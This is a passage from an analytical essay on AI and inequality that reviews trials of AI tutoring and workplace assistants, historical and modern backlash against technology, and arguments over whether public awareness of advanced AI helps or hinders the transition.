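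Students in these classes improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Google equates this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is high partly because students in those countries usually learn little in a year, only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations by this comparison. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google had an interest in a good result, though an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

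Stronger students gained the most. On Google's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. The trial raised the average but widened the gap between students who had equal access in the same classroom. Google suspects that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held some students back. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) accepts on Google's behalf that its tools need to do more for the students who need them most.

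In Tennessee, AI tutoring seems to have made little difference because students hardly used it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. They randomly chose which grades in each school would practise maths on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily sessions for students who were behind. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier research suggests students would have gained about as much from the same practice without AI.

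Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. Students usually didn't ask for help in sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for keen students but that most students don't use it that way.

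In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a higher estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for students who took part actively for a full year. That is a fair measure of what steady practice could achieve, but it doesn't show that the AI was responsible. At about $15 per student, the programme may be good value even if the AI added nothing.

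At the University of Maryland, Jing Liu and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer their students an AI assistant that drew on course materials. Among students taking the same courses, those with access had final grades 4.12 points lower out of 100, or about 0.37 standard deviations. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian account of the study, reports that the drop for the full sample was 2.88 points and not statistically significant. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports that the estimated harm was larger for first-generation students.

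This result is hard to explain because only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the assistant. If it had harmed only its users, they would have had to lose an average of roughly 28 points each to lower the overall average by 4.12. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests that offering the assistant may have signalled to students that AI was acceptable in general, leading them to use other chatbots. That could be right, but with only 30 instructors, differences between them could also account for some of the drop.

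A larger university trial found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design their own uses of AI, such as practice tutors and role-play with simulated customers. They randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would wait a term. Students' exam scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on how the analysis weighted large classes. Most of these exams were supervised and on paper, so students couldn't use AI on them. The trial covered 7,200 students, mostly in practical courses such as statistics and data analysis.

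Li and colleagues attribute the results to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. That seems plausible, but no class in the trial received a standard chatbot for comparison. The instructors had also volunteered and received regular technical support, so a university that simply told its staff to design something might get worse results.

### Why the results differ

Who gains seems to depend heavily on whether the task has a fixed goal. A support worker is trying to solve the customer's stated problem, and Cruces and colleagues gave their participants three specific questions to answer. In both cases AI could supply most of a good answer, so people who would have struggled alone gained most. The Kenyan owners, however, had to work out what was wrong with their businesses and which changes were worth making, and they could lose money if they chose badly.

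Open tasks also require people to judge what AI produces, which is harder for those who know less about the subject. In a 2023 experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, those who practised maths with ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems but scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it (The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024)). ChatGPT got only about half of the problems right, but its users didn't think they had learned less. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but a student who copies a correct answer may not learn much from it either.

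Teachers and tutors can structure how students use AI so that students have less to judge for themselves. In the Turkish experiment, another group used a chatbot that had the correct solutions built in and gave hints instead of answers. They did as well on the later test as students who had practised without AI. In a British trial, expert tutors checked every message from an AI tutor before students saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that these students did at least as well as those with human tutors.

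Two experiments with AI for teachers and tutors help separate these explanations. Stanford researchers gave online maths tutors an assistant that suggested how to respond to a student's mistake, using strategies developed with expert teachers. Students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and those with weaker tutors were 9 points more likely (Langreo, 2024, *What Happens When an AI Assistant Helps the Tutor*). In an experiment with 193 teachers in Turkey, researchers gave a randomly selected group an assistant customised to the national curriculum. Those teachers mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Students' results didn't change on average, but the students of weaker teachers did worse (The Hechinger Report, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*).

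Weaker staff had the most to gain from help in both cases, but the American tutors had to choose a short reply to one mistake, while the Turkish teachers had to judge the quality of a whole lesson. The weaker teachers may have been more likely to use the lesson unchanged.

Structure doesn't fully explain the results. The Tennessee students used AI in scheduled lessons with a teacher present, yet few of them asked it for help. The Sierra Leone lessons were highly structured and still helped stronger students more. In an experiment with 334 university students, Fischer, Rau and Rilke found that those who could use an AI tutor from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own. University students preparing for an exam with a reward may need less protection from shortcuts than teenagers doing compulsory maths.

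Design details probably matter more than the number of restrictions. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested several designs with more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district. The most promising one built AI help into a system where students had to master a topic before moving on, though the evidence for lasting gains was weak.

Finally, workers benefit from an AI assistant only while they have a job to use it in. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, and they note that when beginners perform better, a company might hire more of them or develop AI to replace them. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, says the evidence is mixed on whether AI has caused the decline in junior hiring in the United States, and cites studies in Denmark and Australia that find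 little sign of such an effect.

Leigh also worries about countries such as India and the Philippines, which sell services to richer countries. An AI assistant that helps a call-centre worker in Manila write fluent English could at first bring her employer more business and later replace her. AI could reduce inequality among workers while owners of capital gain more than any of them, as the ownership argument predicts.

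### Lessons and bans

These experiments give governments a reason to teach people how to use AI as well as provide it. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which began in 2025, gives upper-secondary students AI tools and trains their teachers. The State University of New York has adopted an AI-literacy requirement across its 64 campuses, according to Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026).

Training teachers along with students fits the evidence from Sierra Leone better than only handing out accounts. But a programme that reaches every school at once has no comparison group. If test scores rise, the government won't know whether the cause was the lessons, better AI models or something unrelated. Starting the programme a year earlier in some randomly chosen schools would help answer that at little extra cost.

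The two largest American school districts have chosen restrictions instead. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle-school students, and Los Angeles a moratorium for students of all ages. The Turkish experiment with ChatGPT supports some caution, particularly with children who can't yet tell whether an explanation makes sense. Homework has also become a poor measure of what students know. *aiX Weekly* describes two studies, one of 26,811 students and one of 500,000 grades at Berkeley, that found a gap between homework scores and exam results in courses exposed to AI.

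A complete ban also blocks the uses that seem to work. The Sierra Leone students were in grades 7 and 8, and under a strict ban a New York teacher couldn't give similar lessons to students of the same age. Schools also have little control over AI use at home. A child whose parents pay for a good model and can explain its mistakes may keep learning with AI, while a classmate has only a free chatbot that does his homework for him. A rule that allowed AI in teacher-led lessons but kept it out of exams would address the main danger without leaving all the useful practice to families.

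The evidence for any such rule is thin. Education Week reported in November on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 of them, about 3 per cent, could test cause and effect. Students in those studies generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently. Maryland's experience suggests that waiting for evidence can be worthwhile, since the university had considered giving its assistant to every instructor and decided to test it first.

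### How long education takes

Schools change a workforce slowly because most workers left school long ago. If people work for about 40 years, new entrants replace roughly 2.5 per cent of the workforce each year. Even if every school leaver from 2027 onwards had learned to use AI well, only about a quarter of workers would have had those lessons by 2037. A child who starts school at six in 2026 won't finish until the late 2030s.

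AI changes much faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If that continued through a three-year degree, task length would grow about 90-fold, so a first-year course on what AI can and can't do would be badly out of date by graduation. Before the Sierra Leone trial had finished, Google replaced the Gemini model the students were using.

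Short courses for adults can spread much more quickly. Google's partners trained the Sierra Leone teachers in five to six hours on a single day, and at that length an employer could train its whole staff within months. A day's training can teach a shopkeeper how to question an AI assistant, but it may not teach her enough about business to choose between its suggestions. Business knowledge takes longer to learn but stays useful for longer, because a shopkeeper who can work out her own profit on each sale can check a discount recommended by any current or future model.

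## Whether exclusion from a technology leads to unrest or conflict

People may resent those who gain more from a technology but never act on that resentment. Unequal access makes the transition rougher only if they act, for example by rioting, voting for a reversal or taking up arms.

People could turn to unrest or conflict because they lack a technology or because other people's use of it harms them. A patient who can't get a new drug has the first grievance, and getting the drug would end it. A weaver whose employer buys a machine to do her work has the second. Giving her a machine as well wouldn't bring back her wages, so she needs compensation, other work or fewer machines. The two grievances can overlap. If a baker loses money because his landlord has a better AI agent, access to a better agent would reduce the harm.

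### Machine-breaking

The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, had access to the technology they opposed. Many of the stocking-makers among them worked on knitting frames every day, often renting them from their employers. They objected to employers using untrained workers to make shoddy goods on the frames, which drove down pay.

Better statistical evidence comes from the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, when farm labourers and village craftsmen in 45 English counties burned barns, attacked officials and broke threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers.

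In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of the parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one. That difference alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots, since farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry, or something else may have encouraged both machine use and riots.

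Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to isolate the effect of threshing machines on riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Soil type thus affected how many machines a parish had, but gave people no obvious separate reason to riot in 1830. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, although they had not been more riotous before.

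By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That estimate seems high compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish because most machines never appeared in an advertisement or a survey. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 11 per cent had an advertisement for one. If the sources missed machines at that rate everywhere, the estimate would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine.

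Harm from threshing machines explains the riots much better than lack of access to them. If labourers had rioted because they lacked the machines, parishes without any should have had more unrest than parishes with them. Labourers who owned no wheat would also have had little use for a threshing machine, even a free one.

In parishes close to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in distant parishes. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. Voth told the American Economic Association that someone will always be ready to start unrest, and that it is harder to explain why conditions allowed it to spread.

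The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The riots may still have slowed technological change. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas.

### Robots and radical-right votes

People who lose work to machines today are more likely to respond by voting than through unrest or conflict. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They couldn't rely on voters' current jobs to tell who had been affected, because a man who drives a delivery van after robots took the car factory jobs he would once have done would look unaffected.

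Three researchers at Bocconi University estimated each voter's exposure to robots from the jobs a person with the same characteristics would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was installing robots. According to the university, voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support a radical-right party than voters at the 25th. This is a large difference because average support was only about 5 per cent.

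The people most exposed to robots may differ from other voters in ways that also affect how they vote. Anelli and colleagues still found a link between exposure and voting after allowing for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, worries about status and the effects of globalisation. Their earlier working paper, *We Were the Robots* (2019), also looked at election results by district. It predicted robot adoption in each country from adoption in other countries, so that local politics couldn't explain the result, and again found more support for nationalist and radical-right parties.

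Left-wing parties promised to share the gains but won no extra votes from these voters, even though other studies find that workers at risk of automation want governments to do more about inequality. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises of redistribution have become less believable and that weaker unions no longer connect factory workers to the left. Radical-right parties promise general protection and a return to an earlier way of life. People hurt by AI might therefore vote for tighter borders rather than changes to AI policy, in which case better access to AI wouldn't meet any demand they were making.

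### Protests for access

People sometimes protest because they can't get a technology. In South Africa, the Treatment Action Campaign marched, went to court and in 2003 began a campaign of civil disobedience to get AIDS drugs into public hospitals. The government agreed to a national treatment programme later that year. The protesters knew that the drugs worked and that patients elsewhere were taking them, and people were dying because of the delay. Few AI products meet all those conditions today, though an AI-designed cancer treatment could.

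Losing access to a technology can provoke more unrest than never having had it. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. The protests that followed turned violent, more than 70 people died, and the prime minister resigned. But the protesters were also angry about corruption, and they continued after the government lifted the ban, so the ban probably triggered a revolt that had deeper causes.

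When Anthropic cut off two of its models in June 2026, the most visible response was a letter from technology executives. Other models were still available, and most people had never used those two. A government that suddenly switched off an AI system that people used to run their businesses and look after their parents could face unrest more like Nepal's.

Protests against a technology's harms are easier to count than protests over being denied access to it. Attacks on machines leave a record, but people can't complain about going without a technology they have never heard of, such as the obstetric forceps that the Chamberlen family kept secret. The small number of famous revolts over access is therefore weak evidence that exclusion is harmless.

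### Inequality and civil war

The argument that exclusion leads to conflict also draws on research about civil war. Well-known studies in the early 2000s found no link between civil war and income inequality among individuals. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) looks at inequality between ethnic groups instead. It argues that members of an ethnic group compare it with others and may resent the difference as unjust, and that the group's existing networks can help them organise a rebellion.

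They estimated each ethnic group's output per person, *g*, by laying maps of where the groups lived over a map of economic output in 1990. They compared this with the country's average, *G*, by calculating [ln(*g*/*G*)]², which is zero for a group at the average and has the same value for a group with twice the average as for a group with half of it. They then recorded which groups had links to rebels who started a civil war between 1991 and 2005.

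Groups whose output was far above or below the average were more likely to fight. In the main model, a group with half or twice the average output had about 2.3 times the odds of entering a civil war in a given year as a similar group at the average. For a group with a third or three times the average output, the odds were about eight times those of a similar group at the average. Exclusion from central government roughly tripled the odds at any level of wealth.

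Rich groups may rebel because they think they are subsidising everyone else. Slovenia and Croatia, which broke away from Yugoslavia in 1991, were its richest republics. If a few regions become very rich from AI, they might resist sharing the money, so unrest could come from them as well as from the regions that miss out.

These results rest on only 52 outbreaks of war in the full data and 42 in the main model, which left out groups of under half a million people. Group inequality seemed to raise the risk of wars over territory, but there was no such evidence for wars over control of the government. The economic map is of poor quality for some countries, including Myanmar. *Triangulating horizontal inequality* (2015), a follow-up by Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann, acknowledged that the link was still controversial, partly because it is hard to measure.

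Income is also very different from access to a technology, but the research still suggests which gaps in AI would be most dangerous. If some people in every town have good AI and others don't, those without it have little in common to organise around. A system that works well in the capital's language but badly in the language of a poorer province would give a whole ethnic group the same complaint. If the group also has no ministers or generals, it has fewer peaceful ways to put things right, and improving the AI wouldn't give it political representation.

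### The tunnel effect

Inequality can grow for years without causing trouble. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, explain this with a traffic jam in a two-lane, one-way tunnel. When the right lane starts to move, drivers in the left lane cheer up because they expect to move soon too. If only the right lane keeps moving, they begin to suspect foul play, and some will cross the double line.

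Hirschman, an economist who worked on poor countries, called this early tolerance the tunnel effect. In a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half of the residents said their own situation had got worse over five years. Most still thought that industry had benefited people like them, because friends and acquaintances had found jobs. Hirschman compared this tolerance to a loan that falls due. People can turn against the system without any particular event to trigger it, so their rulers may get no warning.

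Rothschild's mathematical appendix gives a simple version. Suppose one group's income grows at a rate *g* while another group's stays the same. If the second group feels neither envy nor goodwill, its satisfaction after *t* years has risen by

*s* × *g* × *t* × e^(−*ht*)

where *s* is how strongly its members expect to share in the gains and *h* is how quickly they lose hope. Satisfaction peaks after 1/*h* years and then slides back towards where it began. If *h* is 0.1, the peak comes after ten years. With some envy it comes sooner, and people end up less satisfied than they were at the start.

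In this model, if the leaders' income grows four times as fast, the others' hopes rise four times as high but still begin to fall in the same year. Very fast AI progress could therefore help if ordinary people got their share within a few years, while they were still hopeful. Otherwise, their hopes would fall from a higher peak. The model assumes that people are equally patient however fast growth is, but those who see new advances every month may not be willing to wait ten years.

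Falling prices could sustain the tunnel effect, in which people tolerate others getting ahead because they expect their own turn to come. Someone who gets last year's best model for free can see her own access improving. But Hirschman expected the effect to be weak or absent where one ethnic group or foreigners took most of the opportunities, or where people attributed success to favouritism. Most countries import their best AI from the United States or China. When a company or a foreign government chooses a model's first users, those left waiting may well suspect favouritism, even if the choice is sensible.

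Other people's progress can also look like a threat. A driver in the tunnel loses nothing when the other lane moves, but an accountant who hears that a rival firm has replaced its junior staff with AI agents has reason to think she will be replaced next. She might not feel hopeful even at first.

Hirschman's theory is better at explaining events than predicting them, because one can always attribute a country's calm to hope, or its revolt to the loss of hope, after the fact. Hirschman admitted that it may be impossible to know in advance whether a country has much tolerance for inequality.

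### Vaccines that stayed in rich countries

Excluding people from a technology can hurt those who have it, even if nobody rebels. In early 2021 rich countries had reserved most of the world's COVID-19 vaccines. *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* (Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues, 2021) estimated what this would cost by combining a model of how the virus spreads with data on trade between 65 countries and 35 industries.

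A fully vaccinated country would still lose money because its customers abroad would buy less while they were ill or afraid to go out, and its factories would run short of parts when foreign suppliers closed. In the most realistic scenario, rich countries vaccinated everyone within four months, while poorer ones reached half of their people by the end of the year. Compared with immediate vaccination everywhere, this cost the world between $1.8 trillion and $3.8 trillion, including $0.4 trillion to $1.9 trillion for rich countries.

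Across the scenarios, rich countries bore between 13 and 49 per cent of the loss, or $0.2 trillion to $2.6 trillion. Making and distributing vaccines for the whole world would have cost an estimated $27.2 billion, so even the smallest loss to rich countries was about seven times the cost of preventing it.

The highest figures depend on the strict assumption that firms can't replace lost inputs and workers can't change jobs. If a builder's steel supplier closes, for example, the builder can't find another supplier or borrow steel from a carmaker next door. Çakmaklı and colleagues defended this as realistic for a single year but accepted that switching suppliers and jobs would probably reduce the costs later. A revised version of *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* gave lower and upper bounds that depend on how easily firms can replace one input with another, and still found that vaccinating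 poorer countries was a very good investment for rich ones. The International Chamber of Commerce, which promotes international trade, paid for the original study.

These are a model's projections, and money alone couldn't have produced billions of doses immediately. But the argument relies only on trade and doesn't assume that anyone was angry. No government went to war over vaccines. Some of the most disruptive vaccine protests took place in rich countries, where doses were plentiful and people objected to rules that pressed them to take one. In early 2022, for example, truck drivers and their supporters blocked the centre of Ottawa for weeks.

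The comparison between vaccines and AI works best for defences against cyberattacks or new diseases, where one country's weakness exposes its neighbours. It works less well for AI in general, because a foreign supplier can still deliver steel without the newest model. Vaccines are also much safer to share than AI.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Wider access can make things worse if it comes before people and institutions are ready. A SIM card in Myanmar could cost hundreds of dollars under military rule. In 2014 two foreign phone companies began selling them for about $1.50, and millions of people went online for the first time, mostly through Facebook. By 2018 the gap in access had narrowed greatly, and Facebook had about 20 million users in a country of just over 50 million people.

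Nationalist monks and army officers in Myanmar used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2014 a false rumour of rape spread on the site and set off riots in Mandalay in which two men died. Facebook had only a couple of Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later described Facebook as a useful tool for those who wanted to spread hate, and the company accepted that it hadn't done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence.

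Nobody knows how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. Myanmar's army had driven out more than 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. The officers who planned the 2017 campaign had soldiers and helicopters and didn't need Facebook to start it, though it probably helped them win public support.

Myanmar also shows that people can have equal access to a technology by every usual measure but far less protection from its harms. People there got the same product as Americans but hardly any of the moderation, and they had little experience of judging what they read online. A chatbot whose safeguards work well in English but poorly in Burmese would repeat that mistake.

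### What opponents of data centres want

The largest organised resistance to AI so far is local opposition to data centres. In February 2026, more than 300 people attended a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, about a fairly small data centre. The council unanimously rejected it less than two weeks after the plan became public, and reinstated the park originally planned for the site. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups in the United States rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion.

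In July, New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. Tom's Hardware's *Over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers* (2026) reported close to 70 local bans in August, while Jefferson Public Radio reported more than 300 in October. The movement has grown, but not fast enough to explain the difference, so the two counts probably include different kinds of restriction.

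Protesters against data centres rarely seem to ask for access to AI. An organiser quoted in Truthdig's *The Data Center Backlash Uniting America* (2026) mentions higher electricity bills and water shortages. In Seattle, campaigners objected that five proposed data centres would use as much energy as a third of the city. About 100 people in Philadelphia demanded a three-year halt until the city had stricter rules, according to International Business Times' *AI Data Center Backlash Grows as Philadelphia Protesters Demand Moratorium* (2026). TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (2026) reports that more than 100 European organisations also asked for a temporary halt, and that their complaints included jobs and surveillance.

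The organisers do not lack technology either. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people, who coordinate through encrypted chats, share public records online and film council meetings. Many had never tried to influence local government before.

Politicians have mostly offered compensation. A bill that would make large data centres pay for the power grid upgrades they need passed a committee of the House of Representatives 52–0. That should satisfy people whose main worry is their electricity bill. It would also ease some of the anger about public subsidies, such as a tax break that cost Ohio $11.6 billion in 2025, 11 times the original projection. But money won't satisfy everyone. A farming family in Kentucky turned down an offer of ten times the value of its land.

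Some opponents of data centres want less AI, but many may only want the building to go somewhere else. A campaigner can consistently use a chatbot to write her speech against a data centre, since her complaint may be about noise and water. The industry suspects ordinary reluctance to have anything built nearby, and some commentators accuse national environmental groups of funding what look like local campaigns. Even if these accusations were true, the protests would not be a demand for access to AI. People who can't afford a good AI model have no reason to protest outside a data centre, so the protests can't be used to measure how many people feel excluded.

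The remedies can also work against each other. If bans make computing power scarce, AI companies may raise prices or tighten the limits on free accounts. A town that uses a ban to protect its water supply could then make AI slightly less affordable for people elsewhere who want more of it.

### Unrest in a faster transition

Threshing machines had existed for more than 40 years when the Swing riots began, and labourers near the towns could leave for other work. If AI took over many kinds of work within a few years, fewer people could find other work, and retraining would still take years. The riots may therefore understate the danger. But a fast-growing economy could afford far more generous support than an English parish could in 1830, if its government chose to provide it. The European robot studies cover a slow change that affected a fairly small part of the workforce, so scaling up their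 results to match the speed of AI would be little better than guessing.

The civil war research is harder to apply. Cederman and colleagues could use a single year's economic map for a 15-year period because the relative wealth of ethnic groups changes slowly. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a gap that opens in three years. Rebels need time to find leaders, money and weapons, so a group might fall far behind before it could fight. By then, a government with automated forces might be too strong to challenge.

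The vaccine model covers a single year, so its short-term assumptions fit a fast transition unusually well. A company can find a new supplier or retrain its staff in five years but not in five weeks. If a cyberattack disabled a country's ports, that country's customers abroad would suffer most before they could make other arrangements.

The data-centre protests show that people can organise within days when they can see what they are opposing and a council has the power to stop it. A company can replace its accountants with software without planning permission or a public meeting. People harmed in this way may take longer to find each other, and by then they may all have been replaced and be unable to strike.

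## Whether wide public awareness helps or hinders

An accountant who learns that software may soon do her job can retrain, save money or campaign for better unemployment benefits. If she finds out only when her employer dismisses her, it is too late for most of that. But the same warning could make her employer automate sooner, to get ahead of competitors. People who expect very fast progress in AI therefore disagree about whether telling everyone helps.

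### Warning people early

Forethought wants to raise awareness because people learn slowly and would have little time to decide if a century of change happened in a decade. A minister who first hears about self-improving AI in the week she must decide whether to halt it will depend on whoever briefs her. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought few important decision-makers had taken the possibility seriously.

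They also feared that people might not notice the change while it was happening. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, there may never be a day when everyone agrees that something serious has begun. They proposed agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half the work of the researchers who build it. That would work only if somebody outside the companies could measure whether the point had been reached.

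Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources after superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Suppose a share's value to a country rises with its square root, so the first gains matter most, and having everything is worth 1. A guaranteed fifth is then worth about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 on average. A country that has already won no longer has this reason to share, so leaders can make such a deal only if they understand what is at stake before the race ends.

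OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that people would learn by using AI. The company planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that people and governments could see the benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. A company that kept its work private until it had something extremely powerful might get only one chance to release it safely. OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if the risks of release came to outweigh the benefits.

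OpenAI's practice has since moved partly away from that plan. It still releases models to the public, but vetted users now get some of them first. In September 2026, it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the world should be able to slow the most advanced development when necessary, so that society can keep up.

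People who worked at OpenAI also disagree about its earlier caution. In 2019 the company first released only a smaller version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. It now calls that decision excessive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that releasing GPT-2 in steps already followed the gradual approach, and that many safety experts thought the staged release sensible given what people knew then.

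Gradual release can teach people only about the models they get to use. If a company keeps its best system to itself for six months, the public's experience is six months out of date. An early model can also leave a false impression. A lawyer who tried a chatbot in 2023, found made-up court cases in its answers and stopped using it may badly underestimate what AI can do now.

Americans became more worried about AI after the first releases. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked them how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 per cent in mid-2023. It was still 52 per cent in June 2026, although the models had improved greatly. These figures don't refute OpenAI's argument, because it hoped experience would help people adapt, and people can adapt while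 worrying. But given these figures, releasing more products is unlikely to reassure people.

### Knowledge that can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides terms for the opposing case. It defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. The clearest examples are detailed instructions, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. But a general idea can be dangerous too. Once a country has exploded a nuclear bomb, others know that one is possible, which makes them more likely to try to build their own.

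Even public information can become more dangerous when people draw attention to it. Someone who wants to kill many people has many methods to choose from, most of which would fail. If experts keep warning that engineered viruses are the greatest threat, they help him choose a more promising one. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Public warnings about what AI could do for terrorists carry the same risk.

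Warning people about a powerful technology can also start a race to build it. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Bostrom considers that fear reasonable at the time, although it turned out to be unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought he had been right to join but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany could be defeated without the bomb. A government warned that superintelligence could give one country control of the world might likewise decide to build it first, and then find it hard to stop.

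MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that the gains from a well-managed transition could be large enough that leaders who understood them would care more about avoiding disaster than about getting a slightly bigger share. But if a leader expects her rival to cheat, learning how valuable superintelligence is gives her more reason to hurry, so the overall effect probably depends on trust.

Alarm could also lead to bad laws, because frightened voters may support banning whatever is easiest to see. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). People who think superintelligence could kill everyone are unlikely to consider the ban crude. Still, the same few weeks of public attention led to both Sanders's bill and Trump's defense of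 going faster.

Secrecy also has risks, and Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. People with access to secrets also gain status and power from them, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Bostrom mentions milder alternatives to suppression, such as putting less effort into finding certain facts or choosing carefully how to present them. When partial information is misleading, the best response may be to publish the rest.

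He didn't conclude that governments should restrict information in general, and he thought ignorance was often more dangerous than knowledge. His argument is strongest for technical details. A newspaper can tell readers that AI might help someone make a virus and leave out the method. His argument is weaker for the general idea that advanced AI would be valuable, which is already widely known. AI companies advertise it to investors, and governments have competed over AI for years.

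Supporters and opponents of wide public awareness are both guessing how people would respond to a warning. Supporters assume that people can turn worry into specific demands and that governments can meet them in time. Opponents assume that the public will panic or that rivals will speed up. They also assume that people deciding in private would make better decisions, which is doubtful when those people run competing companies.

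### What people who understand AI want

Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who understand AI less are keener to use it, for most of the purposes they covered. When four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, were asked to predict the result, between 64 and 74 per cent of each expected the opposite.

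In one study, Tully and colleagues gave 234 undergraduates a 25-question test about AI, then asked how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Students with ten more correct answers on the test scored about half a point lower on this scale, on average. The pattern remained after excluding the 42 per cent of students who failed an attention check.

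A comparison of 27 countries showed a similar pattern. A doubling of a country's AI talent score was associated with about six percentage points less agreement with positive statements about AI, or a little under four after adjusting for human development. This is weaker evidence about ordinary people, because the talent score depends heavily on specialists and the courses they take.

Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who reads a chatbot's moving letter of condolence may be amazed that a machine can sympathise, but less so if they know the chatbot learned from patterns in human writing. In the last study, the pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. For those, people who knew more about AI were more willing to rely on it.

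In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew more about AI thought it was more capable and were less afraid of its effect on humanity, but were slightly less interested in using it. The finding about fear may be the most useful one for the transition. It suggests that education might calm people without making them more interested in using AI, which a government that wants to avoid a backlash would probably accept, though a company selling chatbots might not.

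These studies compared people who already knew more about AI with people who knew less. None of them taught participants about AI, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Tully and colleagues ruled out some of these differences, including general knowledge and enthusiasm for new technology, in a study of 401 people. The tests covered how AI works and where companies use it, so someone could get full marks without having thought about superintelligence.

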